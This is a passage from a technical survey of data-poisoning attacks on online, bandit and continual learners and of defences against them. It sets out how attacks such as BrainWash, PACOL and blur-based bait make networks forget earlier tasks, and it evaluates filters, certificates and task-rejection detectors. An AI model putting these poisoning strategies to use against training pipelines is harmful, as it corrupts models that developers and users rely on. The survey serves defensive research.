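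The learner in their experiments was a linear classifier trained by online gradient descent on 400 examples. It started from a classifier trained on separate data and reached more than 90% accuracy without an attack. The datasets were synthetic points, spam emails, handwritten ones and sevens, and images of sandals and boots. The first two shortcuts mostly chose these positions:

| Learner's step size | Harming the final model | Harming every model |
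|---|---|---|
| Constant | End | Start, or spread out |
| Falling as $1/\sqrt{t}$ | End | Start, or spread out |
| Falling as $1/t$ | Start | Start |

The middle column agrees with the one-parameter model, where whether early or late corruption counts more depends on the penalty schedule. When every version matters, early corruption has an advantage because it affects more versions.

Attacks on the final model generally did more damage, and the learner whose step size fell as $1/t$ was the most vulnerable. Wang and Chaudhuri suspect that both results arise because the model depends heavily on a small number of examples. They recommend averaging the parameters over the latter half of the stream but did not test this. Attacks that ignored the order of the stream, or that only flipped labels, did less damage than the best online attack.

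### Planning without knowing the future

Few attackers know the whole stream in advance. Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, consider one who knows the learner's update rule and current parameters but has seen only past data and the current example. The attacker can alter every example, at a price that depends on the size of the change, so there is no fixed $K$ or $M$. The cost to the attacker in each round is

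$$g_t=\lambda\,g_{\text{nef}}(w_t)+g_{\text{per}}(z_t,a_t)$$

The first term measures how far the model is from what the attacker wants, weighted by $\lambda$. The second is a penalty for changing the clean example $z_t$ into $a_t$. The attacker tries to minimise the expected sum of these terms over all rounds, with later rounds discounted.

Choosing how to alter an online learner's training examples is a problem in optimal control, the theory of steering a system over time to minimize an objective. The learner is the system, and the altered examples are the controls. Zhang and colleagues' attacker uses past data to simulate a possible future, plans changes for the next $h$ rounds, makes only the first, and plans again when the next example arrives. An alternative attack uses a neural network, trained once beforehand, to choose each change.

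In one test, the learner tracked the centres of two groups of numbers. The true centres were −1 and 1, the learner's estimates started at −2 and 2, and the attacker wanted to push them to −3 and 3. The attacker's total discounted costs over 500 rounds were:

| Attacker | Cost |
|---|---|
| Makes no changes | 3,643 |
| Minimises the cost of the current round | 3,372 |
| Plans 100 rounds ahead | 1,265 |
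| Uses a network trained in advance | 1,267 |
| Knows all future data | 1,256 |

The planning attacker achieved more than 99% of the saving possible with full knowledge of the future, compared with 11% for the short-sighted one. It made large changes in the early rounds to move the estimates quickly, and then needed only small ones to hold them in place. The short-sighted attacker never made the large early changes. A defender who can limit the change to each example slows this strategy, and the first rounds offer the best chance of detecting it.

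Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in ten tests on real datasets, five with a linear classifier and five with a clustering algorithm. In seven tests, the attacker had enough computing time to plan 80 rounds ahead and did as well as an attacker with full knowledge of the future. In the other three, the attacker could plan only 20 rounds ahead, and the pre-trained network did better.

They also prove that an attacker with an imperfect estimate of the data distribution loses at most

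$$\frac{\gamma\,C_{\max}\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

compared with one who knows the distribution. Here $\varepsilon$ is the total error in the estimated probabilities, $C_{\max}$ is the largest possible cost per round, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With their value of $\gamma=0.99$, this bound is informative only if $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.01, so the experiments are much stronger evidence than the theorem that such attackers do well.

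### A learner that chooses what it sees

In a bandit problem, the learner repeatedly picks one of several options and sees only the reward for its choice. A news site, for example, learns whether a visitor clicks on the headline it displays but not whether they would have clicked on another. A good bandit algorithm soon concentrates on the best option and rarely tries the others, so its regret grows only as $\log T$.

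Liu and Shroff (2019) prove in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* that an attacker can exploit this efficiency. The attacker wants the learner to choose a particular inferior option, the target. Whenever the learner picks a different option, the attacker lowers the reward enough to make that option look worse than the target, but leaves the target's own rewards unchanged.

The target now looks like the best option, so a good algorithm picks the others only about $\log T$ times, and the attacker alters rewards only in those rounds. Suppose the best option has an average reward of 1 and the target has an average reward of 0. If the learner tries the best option 500 times in 100,000 rounds and the attacker subtracts 1.1 each time, the attacker changes the rewards by a total of 550 while the learner loses 99,500 in rewards. The attacker does not need to know the learner's algorithm,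 and it can estimate the true averages from the rewards and add a margin for uncertainty. With high probability, the total change to the rewards is of order $\log T$ and the learner's regret is linear in $T$.

The same number of corrupted rounds would add only a logarithmic amount to the regret of Van Erven and colleagues' learner. That learner receives a gradient in every round, so it can keep improving from the clean ones. A bandit learner gets information about the better option only by choosing it, and the attacker corrupts exactly those rounds, so the clean rounds contain information only about the attacker's target.

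It also matters whether the attacker acts before or after the learner chooses. Liu and Shroff note that robust bandit algorithms already existed for attackers who must corrupt the rewards of all the options before the learner chooses, whereas their own attacker sees the choice first. A learner could force this attacker to use much more corruption by continuing to try every option at a fixed rate, but its regret would then grow linearly even without an attack.

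They also studied a learner that updates only after a large batch, with an attacker who edits the recorded rewards before the update. In 1,000 simulations with five options and 1,000 rounds of data, attacks on three standard algorithms always succeeded. The changes amounted to less than 10%, 2% and 5% of the size of the original rewards for the three algorithms, measured by the square root of the sum of squares. Telikani and Gandomi (2026), in *An Adversarial Nested Bandit Approach for Neural Contextual Bandits*, studied bandit learners that use neural networks and derived a lower bound on the victim's regret that grows linearly with the number of attacks.

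### Which filters work in practice

Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019), in *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, compared three filters for a two-class linear classifier. The norm filter rejects inputs whose norm is too large. The centroid filter rejects inputs too far from the average of their labelled class. The slab filter measures this distance only along the line joining the two class averages, so an input can pass even if it is far from its class average in directions perpendicular to that line.

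Their theory covers an attacker who adds examples to the stream to steer the classifier to a chosen target. The attacker can always do this against the norm filter, and the number of examples needed to get within a distance $\delta$ of the target grows only as $\log(1/\delta)$. A stricter limit on length slows the attack but also removes clean data. If their thresholds are strict enough, the centroid and slab filters can make some targets unreachable, however many examples the attacker adds.

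The experiments used medical records of breast tumours, handwritten 1s and 7s, images of bags and sandals, and film reviews from IMDB. In the first test, the attacker added 80 to 200 examples to the end of the stream, trying to reverse the direction of the classifier's weights. The slab filter made this impossible over the widest range of thresholds, including some that kept 70% to 80% of the clean examples.

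In the second test, the attacker did not know the future data and supplied 10% of the examples, at random positions in streams of 400 or 1,000 examples. Wang and colleagues measured the error on clean examples as they arrived. The slab filter worked best on all four datasets, and the norm filter worked worst overall. The centroid filter beat the norm filter on every dataset except the film reviews. The lowest error usually came from thresholds that kept 70% or 90% of the clean examples, because stricter filters slowed learning and looser ones admitted too much poison.

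The attacks did the least damage on the tumour data, which has only nine features and is easy to learn. On the film reviews, under weak defences, they could cause more errors than there were poisoned examples. Wang and colleagues explain the difference with two artificial tasks, each defended by a norm filter and with one poisoned example for every ten clean ones. In the first, the input is 1 or −1 and the label is its sign, so a single clean example contains everything the learner needs, and the attacker can cause errors on at most 10% of the clean examples. The second has 10,000 dimensions, and each clean example provides information about only one. A poisoned example can affect all of them at once, and the attacker can, with probability above 0.99, cause errors on at least half of the first million clean examples. The damage an attack budget can do therefore depends heavily on how fast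 clean data repair it.

The centroid and slab filters compute their class averages from an initial set of clean data that the attacker cannot change. This requirement is hard to meet in class-incremental learning, where the first examples of a new class may come from the attacker.

### Certificates against an attacker who adapts

Bose and colleagues compute upper bounds, called certificates, on the long-run average of a loss $\ell_{\text{adv}}$ that the attacker wants to increase. These bounds cover every permitted attack, whereas testing a filter against known attacks can't rule out a more damaging one. In each round, the learner receives the attacker's example with a fixed probability $\epsilon$ and a clean one otherwise. The attacker sees every set of parameters the learner has had so far and can choose any example within a permitted range.

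The calculation uses a function $\Phi(w)$ that assigns a number to every parameter setting. Writing $w'$ for the parameters after the next update and $z$ for the attacker's example, the long-run average loss is at most

$$\sup_{w,\,z}\left\{\ell_{\text{adv}}(w)+\mathbb{E}\left[\Phi(w')\right]-\Phi(w)\right\}$$

To see why, call this maximum $c$. The loss in any round is at most $c$, plus the current value of $\Phi$, minus its expected value after the update. If we add these inequalities over many rounds, all the values of $\Phi$ cancel except the first and the last, whose contribution to the average goes to zero. Every suitable $\Phi$ gives a valid upper bound, and Bose and colleagues search among quadratic functions for the one that gives the lowest.

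A small example, not from their paper, shows how close such a certificate can be to the error under the worst attack. The learner estimates a mean, whose true value is 0, by moving its estimate a tenth of the way towards each new number. Clean numbers have a standard deviation of 1, and the attacker supplies 5% of the numbers, each between −10 and 10. Without an attack, the average squared error is 0.05. An attacker who always sends 10 raises it to 0.55, and the best quadratic certificate gives an upper bound of 0.71, so the error under the worst possible attack is between 0.55 and 0.71.

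Bose and colleagues defend mean estimation by adding random noise to each update. In tests with 20 dimensions, they report much lower error with this defence than without one. This is surprising because the noise is independent of the data and averages to zero. An attacker who knows the noise can subtract its effect and choose the same examples as without the defence, so in theory the noise can only add to the worst-case expected squared error.

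For linear classifiers, the defence is a penalty of $\tfrac{\sigma}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$ on the size of the parameters. With step size $\eta$ and inputs of length at most 1, each update multiplies the parameters by $1-\sigma\eta$ and then adds a vector of length at most $\eta$. If the parameters start within a distance $1/\sigma$ of zero, they can never leave that region:

$$(1-\sigma\eta)\,\frac{1}{\sigma}+\eta=\frac{1}{\sigma}$$

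The certificate therefore needs to cover only parameters in this region. The classifier's loss there is at most $1+1/\sigma$, which ranges from about 334 to 18 for the penalties Bose and colleagues tried, $\sigma=0.003$ to $0.06$. The certificate can improve on this crude limit by accounting for how rarely the attacker acts and how clean examples pull the parameters back. A stronger penalty shrinks the region but also makes it harder to fit clean data. Bose and colleagues choose $\sigma$ and $\eta$ by minimising the clean loss plus a multiple of the certificate on related tasks. For the task of telling ones from sevens, for example, they used other pairs of digits, such as fours and nines.

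They tested the classifiers on pairs of classes from MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, with the attacker supplying 1% to 5% of the examples. They also tested a linear model that predicts how people rate a chatbot's answers for helpfulness and correctness. On the image tasks, they tried two gradient-based attacks and one that flips labels, and the loss always stayed below the certificate. The true worst case lies between the measured loss and the certificate. Part of the gap may arise because the calculation replaces the classifier's yes-or-no decision to update on a clean example with a continuous value to make the problem solvable.

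The image tests measured damage on the same distribution that supplied the clean examples, so they did not measure forgetting. The definition of $\ell_{\text{adv}}$ also allows a different target distribution, such as the data of an earlier task. A certificate for that target would bound the combined damage from forgetting and poisoning for a linear classifier, though the bound could be high if the earlier data never return.

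## Experiments that corrupt a later task to erase earlier ones

Most guarantees against poisoning hold only for linear models or simple losses, so the evidence about deep networks comes mainly from experiments. In a typical experiment, a network learns several tasks on clean data, an attacker corrupts the data for a later task, and the experimenter compares the network's accuracy on the earlier tasks with that of a network trained only on clean data.

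### Why the learner does not notice the loss

Methods such as EWC estimate how much each parameter matters for a task while that task's data is still available. Afterward, they can measure how far the parameters move, but not how that movement affects predictions on the old task. An attacker can therefore look for parameter changes that measure as small but still damage those predictions.

To approximate the harm from an attack, Hu and Duan add up the Hessians of the losses on all tasks so far. Call the sum for the earlier tasks $P$. If the parameters start where the old loss is lowest, moving them by $\Delta$ raises that loss by about

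$$\tfrac12\,\Delta^\top P\,\Delta$$

A penalty with $H_t=P$ would equal this amount exactly, but EWC keeps only the diagonal. For example, if a model has two parameters and $P$ has 1s on the diagonal and 0.9 elsewhere, raising both parameters by 1 increases the old loss by 1.9, while raising one by 1 and lowering the other by 1 increases it by only 0.1. The diagonal penalty is 1.0 for either change, so an attacker who steers the learner towards the first causes 19 times the damage for the same penalty. The loss on the current task can be the same in both cases, and the learner has no old examples with which to detect the difference.

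Even an exact penalty only discourages forgetting, and a strong enough training signal from the new data can outweigh it. In joint training, clean examples of the old tasks would counteract that signal at every step.

The attacker may lack the old data too. Some experiments give the attacker a sample of it, some let the attacker reconstruct it from the model, and others use attacks that don't need it.

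### A few false examples of an old task

In 2022, Han and colleagues attacked learners that used EWC and synaptic intelligence, a similar method that estimates each parameter's importance during training instead of afterwards. Using variants of MNIST, they corrupted examples in a new task to lower accuracy on one earlier task of the attacker's choice. Pawlak and colleagues compared attacks and reported that this one requires access to the trained model and to data from more than one task.

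The same requirements apply to the attack in *Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks Against Continual Learning Neural Networks* (Li and Ditzler, 2022), which makes a learner forget a chosen task without changing any labels. *PACOL* (Liu and Ditzler, 2023) develops this approach further and compares it with the cruder method of inserting mislabelled examples.

The main test of regularisation used five tasks, each containing all ten handwritten digits rotated to a different angle. The network had two hidden layers of 400 units. The attacker wanted it to forget the first angle and poisoned 1% to 5% of the training data in the fourth and fifth tasks. The label-flipping attack used images from the first task with wrong labels. PACOL instead alters images from the current task, changing no pixel by more than a tenth of the brightness range, and keeps their correct labels. It chooses the changes so that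 training on these images pushes the parameters in roughly the same direction as training on the mislabelled old images would.

The table shows accuracy on the first task after all five. Online EWC is a version that keeps one running estimate of importance.

| Learner | Clean | 1% flipped | 3% flipped | 5% flipped | 5% PACOL, model known | 5% PACOL, architecture unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
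| EWC | 63.2% | 60.8% | 41.1% | 33.0% | 55.7% | 59.6% |
| Online EWC | 64.8% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 32.4% | 52.3% | 59.2% |
| Synaptic intelligence | 54.5% | 44.7% | 29.5% | 21.4% | 42.4% | 47.0% |

Flipped labels did much more damage than PACOL. An attacker who knew neither the parameters nor the architecture had to build PACOL's poison on a substitute network, trained on a separate sample of the first task's data. This version caused a clear drop in accuracy of 7.5 points for synaptic intelligence. For EWC, the drop was only 3.6 points, and the 95% intervals of the clean and poisoned results overlap.

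Liu and Ditzler state that label flipping can do significantly more damage in continual learning than in offline training, but they give no offline results. The claim is plausible. Suppose every task has 10,000 examples, and 1% of the fourth and fifth tasks are mislabelled images from the first. A learner trained on all the tasks together would see 10,000 correct examples of the first task and 200 false ones. After the first task, a continual learner without a buffer would see only the false examples of it, and only the penalty would counteract them.

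The effect of the same share of poison also varies by dataset. Against generative replay, 1% flipped labels cut first-task accuracy from 87.1% to 22.9% on Split MNIST, but only from 78.3% to 76.9% on a five-task split of CIFAR-10.

### Altering a whole task with knowledge of the model

BrainWash, the attack by Abbasi and colleagues, aims at all earlier tasks together. The attacker has the victim's current model and the clean data of the next task, but no old data, and does not know which continual learning method the victim uses. The attacker first reconstructs rough substitutes for the old training images from the model itself, then looks for changes to the new images that will cause the most forgetting. In outline, the objective has two levels:

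$$\max_{\delta}\ \sum_{s<T}\widehat L_s\big(\theta(\delta)\big)\quad\text{where}\quad\theta(\delta)\in\arg\min_{\theta}L_T(\theta;\delta)$$

At the inner level, the victim finds the parameters $\theta$ that best fit the new task $T$ after the attacker has added the changes $\delta$. At the outer level, the attacker wants those parameters to have a high loss $\widehat L_s$ on the substitutes for each old task $s$. The attacker may change each pixel by at most $\epsilon$, with pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1.

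This is the "reckless" attacker, who does not care whether the model learns the new task. The "cautious" attacker expects the victim to check performance on the new task, so also tries to keep the loss on that task's clean data low. Solving either problem exactly would require tracing the effect of every change through the victim's entire training run. Abbasi and colleagues approximate the run by a single training step without any continual learning penalty. An attack based on a better approximation might do more harm, so their results do not establish the most harm possible within $\epsilon$.

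The experiments covered five regularisation methods on CIFAR-100 and miniImageNet, each split into ten tasks, and tinyImageNet, split into twenty. The network was a ResNet-18, a common image model of moderate size, and was given each image's task label at test time. The attacker altered every image in the last task. The table averages the results over the fifteen combinations of method and dataset.

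| Last task | Backward transfer (points) | Accuracy on the last task |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | −3.6 | 62.1% |
| Random noise, $\epsilon=0.1$ | −3.7 | 61.3% |
| Cautious attacker, $\epsilon=0.1$ | −11.2 | 47.4% |
| Reckless attacker, $\epsilon=0.1$ | −14.2 | 40.8% |
| Random noise, $\epsilon=0.3$ | −13.7 | 49.0% |
| Cautious attacker, $\epsilon=0.3$ | −24.4 | 34.9% |
| Reckless attacker, $\epsilon=0.3$ | −27.1 | 26.9% |

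At the smaller size, random noise had almost no effect on old tasks, while the reckless attack roughly quadrupled forgetting. Random noise did as much harm only at three times the pixel limit. The difference is similar for the squared size of the corruption, which $M$ limits. Random noise with $\epsilon=0.3$ has a mean square of about 0.03 per pixel before clipping to the valid range, and the attack with $\epsilon=0.1$ has at most 0.01. The designed corruption therefore caused the same forgetting with about a third of the budget or less.

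The harm from random noise also shows a limit of the linear theory. Zero-mean pixel noise does not average out as zero-mean label noise does in linear regression, probably because the network adapts its features to noisy images.

Results on CIFAR-100 varied widely between methods. The table gives backward transfer in percentage points. Besides EWC, Abbasi and colleagues tested memory aware synapses (MAS), Riemannian walk (RWALK), AFEC and ANCL. AFEC deliberately forgets knowledge that hinders a new task, and ANCL uses a second network to help with new learning.

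| Method | Clean | Cautious, 0.1 | Reckless, 0.1 | Random, 0.3 | Cautious, 0.3 | Reckless, 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | −5.2 | −9.5 | −12.6 | −12.2 | −24.7 | −29.1 |
| MAS | −1.8 | −5.8 | −6.4 | −9.6 | −22.8 | −17.9 |
| RWALK | −6.0 | −16.3 | −14.5 | −25.5 | −32.5 | −21.6 |
| AFEC | −2.9 | −7.9 | −8.8 | −14.4 | −24.2 | −24.6 |
| ANCL | −0.1 | −0.9 | −4.4 | −3.6 | −6.2 | −30.4 |

For Riemannian walk at the larger size, random noise did more harm than the reckless attack, and the cautious attack did the most. An attack that maximised forgetting would do at least as much harm as random noise of the same size, so the approximation sometimes fails badly. The reported figures have no error ranges. On miniImageNet, small random noise raised EWC's accuracy on the last task from 56.8% to 64.2%, which suggests that results can vary by several points from run to run.

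Strong corruption of any kind causes much of the forgetting. With EWC on CIFAR-100, three older poisoning attacks designed for ordinary training produced backward transfer between −19.4 and −22.9, compared with −29.1 for BrainWash.

Abbasi and colleagues also varied the conditions of the attack, using EWC on CIFAR-100:

- **Old data.** Forgetting was 28.2 points when the attacker used real images from old tasks and 28.8 with the reconstructions. Discarding the old data gave the victim no protection, because the model contained enough information to replace them.
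- **Penalty strength.** BrainWash increased forgetting at every strength they tried. A very strong penalty weakened the attack slightly but greatly reduced the victim's overall accuracy.
- **Share of the task.** Forgetting grew with the share of altered images and with $\epsilon$. Altering only a tenth of the last task still had an effect.
- **Length of the sequence.** With 20 tasks of five classes each, corrupting the tenth task led to 17.5 points of forgetting, compared with 1.4 on clean data. Corrupting the twentieth led to 14.0, compared with 2.2.

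The last result comes closest to showing how damage depends on the share of corrupted tasks. When that share fell from a tenth to a twentieth, the extra forgetting fell only from about 16 points to 12. In a plain running average, halving the weight of the corrupted task would halve its effect. A neural network trained with EWC evidently gives its newest task much more influence than a running average would.

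The first version of the paper covered only regularisation methods. The version published at CVPR 2024, a computer vision conference, added two replay methods with a buffer of 1,000 images. The replay experiments used CIFAR-100 in the harder class-incremental setting, with the reckless attacker and $\epsilon=0.3$.

| Method | Clean | Attacker without the buffer | Attacker who can read the buffer |
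|---|---|---|---|
| Experience replay (ER) | −18.9 | −23.1 | −27.7 |
| ER-ACE | −9.8 | −16.6 | −17.0 |

ER-ACE is a variant that treats new and stored examples separately in the loss to limit bias towards the newest task. The attack added between 4 and 9 points of forgetting, less than the 24 points it added for EWC, but the settings differ too much to attribute the whole difference to replay. Accuracy on the last task fell by at least 17 points in every case.

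### Ordinary image corruption and no inside knowledge

In the experiments by Pawlak and colleagues, the attacker has access to only one task's data and uses standard image corruptions such as blur, noise or heavy compression. One version of the attack applies the same corruption to every image in the task. The bait version applies it to only half the classes, as a false clue.

The main learner used learning without forgetting in the class-incremental setting, without a buffer. The attacker blurred images in the third of five tasks for CIFAR-10, and in the fourth of six for CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. The table shows the change in final accuracy after the attack, in percentage points.

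| Dataset | Blurred classes | Earlier tasks | Corrupted task | Later tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | All | −3.2 | −10.3 | +1.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Half | −18.5 | −8.3 | −13.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | All | about −13 | −16.2 | −1.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | Half | about −7 | −17.4 | −7.4 |
| Tiny ImageNet | All | −10.5 | −24.0 | −7.3 |
| Tiny ImageNet | Half | −5.5 | −13.4 | −3.9 |

On CIFAR-10, where the corrupted task has only two classes, bait harmed earlier tasks more than blurring every image did, even though it alters half as many images. Blurring every image did more harm on the two larger datasets, although Pawlak and colleagues describe bait as the stronger attack. The results may differ because a network that has to separate two classes can rely entirely on blur, whereas one with ten or twenty still has to tell the blurred classes from one another.

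Using five kinds of corruption instead of one usually weakened the attack, and the mildest level of corruption had almost no effect outside the corrupted task. The most important condition was the share of images corrupted in the affected classes. Corrupting 80% of them did much less damage than corrupting all of them, and the attack needed at least about 90% to work well. With bait, this is probably because the network can learn from even a few sharp images in a "blurred" class that blur is not a reliable clue.

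Blur needs near-total coverage, whereas 1% to 5% of the data was enough in Liu and Ditzler's results. Their attacker uses a small number of examples that directly contradict an old task, which requires knowledge of that task. Blur contains no information about old tasks, so it has to change most of the network's input.

EWC gave less consistent results because it forgot so much without an attack. On CIFAR-10, its final accuracy on earlier tasks was 11.6% in the clean run, and bait reduced it to 3.7%. On CIFAR-100, one attack lowered accuracy on earlier tasks by 12.6 points immediately after the corrupted task. By the end of the sequence, ordinary forgetting had brought the clean run down to almost the same level as the attacked run. Measuring only final accuracy would hide this damage, even though it would affect anyone who used the model before the sequence ended.

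Blurring a task no longer harmed the others when the buffer held 2,000 clean images. Pawlak and colleagues consider a guaranteed clean buffer unrealistic, since it requires that the attacker corrupted no earlier task.

### Whether accuracy on the new task gives the attack away

The easiest check for a victim is to test the model on the task it has just learned. The table shows what each attacker needs and what evidence the attack leaves in that test. The last two columns give changes from the clean run, in percentage points, measured on clean test images. The experiments use different datasets and settings, so these numbers can't be used to rank the attacks.

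| Attack and learner | Needs the model? | Needs old data? | Altered data | Earlier tasks | Newest corrupted task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped labels, synaptic intelligence | No | Yes | 5% of two tasks | −33.1 (target only) | −0.5 |
| PACOL, synaptic intelligence | Yes | Yes | 5% of two tasks | −12.1 (target only) | +0.6 |
| BrainWash, cautious, $\epsilon=0.1$, EWC | Yes | No | All of one task | −4.3 | −9.5 |
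| BrainWash, reckless, $\epsilon=0.3$, EWC | Yes | No | All of one task | −23.9 | −42.8 |
| Bait, learning without forgetting | No | No | Half of one task | −18.5 | −21.4 |

Two of the attacks alter only a small share of the new task's data, so the network still learns that task normally, and its accuracy on the task would not reveal the attack. The victim would have to test the network on the first task again to find the damage.

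The cautious version of BrainWash still lowers accuracy on the new task, by 15 points at $\epsilon=0.1$ when averaged over all methods and datasets, compared with 21 for the reckless version. In five of the 30 comparisons, accuracy on the new task was lower under the cautious attack than under the reckless one. The best case for the attacker was memory aware synapses on CIFAR-100, where the cautious attack at $\epsilon=0.1$ added 4 points of forgetting and lowered accuracy on the new task by only 1.2 points.

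A victim who knew what accuracy to expect and had clean test images would easily notice a loss of 15 or 20 points, but validation images usually come from the same delivery as the training data. Pawlak and colleagues found that models trained on blurred tasks reached reasonable accuracy on blurred validation images and did much worse on clean ones.

With a small, private set of test images from each old task, a developer would detect large accuracy losses from any of these attacks. The set would require far less storage than a large replay buffer, and the learner would never train on it. However, the developer would detect the damage only after training, and so would also need a saved copy of the earlier model.

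### Filtering examples

Liu and Ditzler tested whether standard outlier filters could find the poison before training. They poisoned 1% of a task's data and let each filter discard up to 5% of it. The table shows the percentage of poisoned examples that each filter caught at the 5% limit. The digits were rotated zeros and ones. "Features" are the internal outputs of a network trained on the first task.

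| Filter | Flipped labels, digits | PACOL, digits | Flipped labels, CIFAR-10 | PACOL, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from class average, pixels | 98.5% | 7.8% | 10.3% | 3.9% |
| Distance from class average, features | 96.4% | 7.9% | 57.6% | 4.5% |
| One-class SVM, features | 66.0% | 18.2% | 52.9% | 57.7% |
| Isolation forest, features | 81.7% | 6.8% | 59.4% | 2.6% |
| Local outlier factor, features | 29.8% | 7.6% | 16.5% | 2.9% |
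| Discarding at random | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

A one-class SVM flags examples outside a boundary drawn around most of the data, an isolation forest flags examples that are easy to separate from the rest, and the local outlier factor flags examples in sparse regions. Most of these filters caught PACOL's images about as often as random discarding would. Some did worse, so by their measures the altered images looked more typical than the average clean image.

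The exception is the one-class SVM on CIFAR-10, which caught more than half of PACOL's images, and 33.7% when limited to discarding 1% of the data. But on the digits it was far worse than a simple distance filter at finding flipped labels. A defender who does not know the type of attack would struggle to pick the right filter.

The limit on discarded data also determines how many clean examples the filter discards by mistake. If 1% of the examples are poisoned and the filter discards 5%, it loses at least 4% of the clean data even if it catches every poisoned example. At the 5% limit, the one-class SVM would discard about 4.5% of the clean CIFAR-10 images, a modest loss for a large task. Liu and Ditzler report how much poison the filters removed, but not how accurate a model trained on the remaining data would be. Halving the poison may not be enough, since 3% flipped labels did most of the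 damage that 5% did.

If the attacker blurs every image in a task, filters that compare images with a clean majority have nothing to compare them with, and the defender has to judge the task as a whole.

### Rejecting whole tasks

Pawlak and colleagues save the model before each task, train on the task, and restore the saved copy if the training looks abnormal. To check this, their detector compares the average activations (outputs) of the network's layers before and after training. They call these differences task vectors, although the term usually refers to differences between a network's weights. The detector adds up the differences layer by layer. The total rises more steeply on a corrupted task, so the detector raises an alarm if the slope, expressed as an angle, exceeds a threshold.

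The defender sets the threshold by training several times on one early task that is assumed to be clean. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also rejects more clean tasks:

| Threshold, from the angles on the clean task | Caught: all classes blurred | Caught: bait | Clean tasks rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest angle | 80% | 60% | 2.2% |
| 90th percentile | 85% | 70% | 2.2% |
| Highest angle minus the interquartile range | 95% | 70% | 8.9% |
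| 75th percentile | 95% | 80% | 20% |

Bait is harder to detect because half the classes remain clean. Pawlak and colleagues report total accuracies of 92.3% for uniform blur and 86.2% for bait with the highest angle as the threshold. These totals depend heavily on the mix of clean and poisoned tasks in the test. The paper describes a mix of 92% clean and 8% poisoned tasks, but its percentages fit 45 clean tasks and 20 poisoned ones. With the mix it describes, a detector that labeled every task clean would also score 92%.

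The hit and false-alarm rates are more informative, but the samples are small. The 2.2% false-alarm rate is one false alarm among 45 clean tasks, so the true rate could be as high as 12%. Even a low false-alarm rate can lead to mostly mistaken rejections when attacks are rare. If one task in 100 is poisoned and the detector catches 70% of attacks with 2.2% false alarms, about three quarters of the tasks it rejects will be clean. The model learns nothing from a rejected task, so a developer would probably want to inspect a suspicious task before discarding it.

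The method also needs a clean task early in the sequence with about the same number of classes as later ones. The tests used attackers who did not know about the detector. An attacker who did know could use milder corruption, but this would do less damage. Hu and Duan's task-to-task verification, by contrast, has a proved error rate, but only for linear regression.

### How far the results carry over

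The largest images in any of these experiments were 84 pixels square, and no sequence had more than 20 tasks. The networks were small by current standards, and most learned from scratch. Abbasi and colleagues motivate the first version of their paper with large language models that have to absorb new web data without forgetting, but they tested only image classifiers. A large pretrained model may forget less because it needs smaller changes to learn a new task. But if the model is publicly available, an attacker may find it easier to obtain or imitate. The experiments do not show which effect is stronger.

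Corrupting an entire task is realistic when a single supplier provides all its data, as with scans from one hospital or recordings from one fleet of vehicles. It is much harder when a developer collects each batch from many sources. Liu and Ditzler cite work by Carlini and colleagues showing that an attacker could poison web-scale datasets for less than $60, but this is stronger evidence for the feasibility of attacks that corrupt a small share of the data than of attacks that corrupt all of it. Attacks that corrupt a small share also require examples from an old task, which may be easy to find if that task used public data.

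Some results are also less realistic because the changes to the images are so large. With $\epsilon=0.3$, BrainWash can change a pixel by almost a third of the full brightness range, which a person would probably notice. Its results at $\epsilon=0.1$ are better evidence about a hidden attack. Blur is visible too, but a developer might mistake it for poor image quality. A faulty camera could cause the same damage if it affected nearly all the images in a task.

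Work since 2025 has extended the threat to other learners and to attackers with less access. Kluss and Bunzel, who mainly study learning blockers, replaced all the images in one CIFAR-10 task with images from the next task and kept the original labels. Forgetting rose by up to about 25 percentage points in ER-ACE, iCaRL and DER, which adds a new feature extractor for each task. They measured forgetting on the corrupted task after the learner had trained on the next one, so the result does not show that the swap erased older tasks. In *Amnesia*, Sharshar, Kummari and Guizani (2026) showed that an insider can increase forgetting without altering any data, by changing which stored examples a replay method uses.

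Sharshar and colleagues also note that researchers rarely report an attack's budget, visibility and impact together. These experiments also lack a comparison of attackers that spend the same budget $M$ against the same learner but corrupt different numbers of tasks $K$. Most of them corrupt one or two tasks, so they provide little evidence about whether corrupting ten tasks lightly would erase more than corrupting one heavily.

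## Does replay help or hurt when data are corrupted?

Attacks that make a learner forget old tasks work best when the learner has nothing to counteract the corrupted data. Replay methods keep a buffer of old examples that can do this, but corrupted data may end up in the buffer too. Replay's effect on corrupted data is easier to understand after looking at its effect on clean data.

### How replay changes the best model

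Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, study a model that produces an old kind of output with probability $\beta$ and a new kind otherwise. In the simplest case, the model already reproduces both kinds exactly, and training adjusts only $\beta$.

Ordinary training on examples minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the data to the model, which measures how badly the model's probabilities fit the data. If the data contain only new outputs, and the two kinds never overlap, the divergence is

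$$\log\frac{1}{1-\beta}$$

This is 0.69 at $\beta=0.5$ and zero at $\beta=0$, so training removes the old behaviour completely. If a share $\lambda$ of the training examples are old, the divergence becomes

$$\lambda\log\frac{\lambda}{\beta}+(1-\lambda)\log\frac{1-\lambda}{1-\beta}$$

which is zero only at $\beta=\lambda$. A model trained on a mix with 10% old examples therefore ends up producing the old kind 10% of the time.

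Mixing the old behaviour into the model instead of the data does not have this effect. If the developer draws 10% of the system's outputs from a frozen copy of the old model and trains the combined system only on new data, the learned $\beta$ falls to zero as before. The remaining old outputs come only from the frozen copy.

Replay works differently in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own outputs. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan represent this kind of training by the reverse divergence, from the model to a target that already includes the old behaviour. Replay does not change the best $\beta$ here, but it reduces the chance that a batch contains no old outputs. Training on such a batch is like training on new data only. If $\beta$ has fallen to 0.01, about 53% of batches of 64 outputs contain no old ones. If the developer draws 5% of each batch from old examples and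 reweights the results to correct for this, the figure drops to 2%. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) found a similar benefit in practice. Replay helped language models recover problems they had stopped solving, which restored a training signal on those problems.

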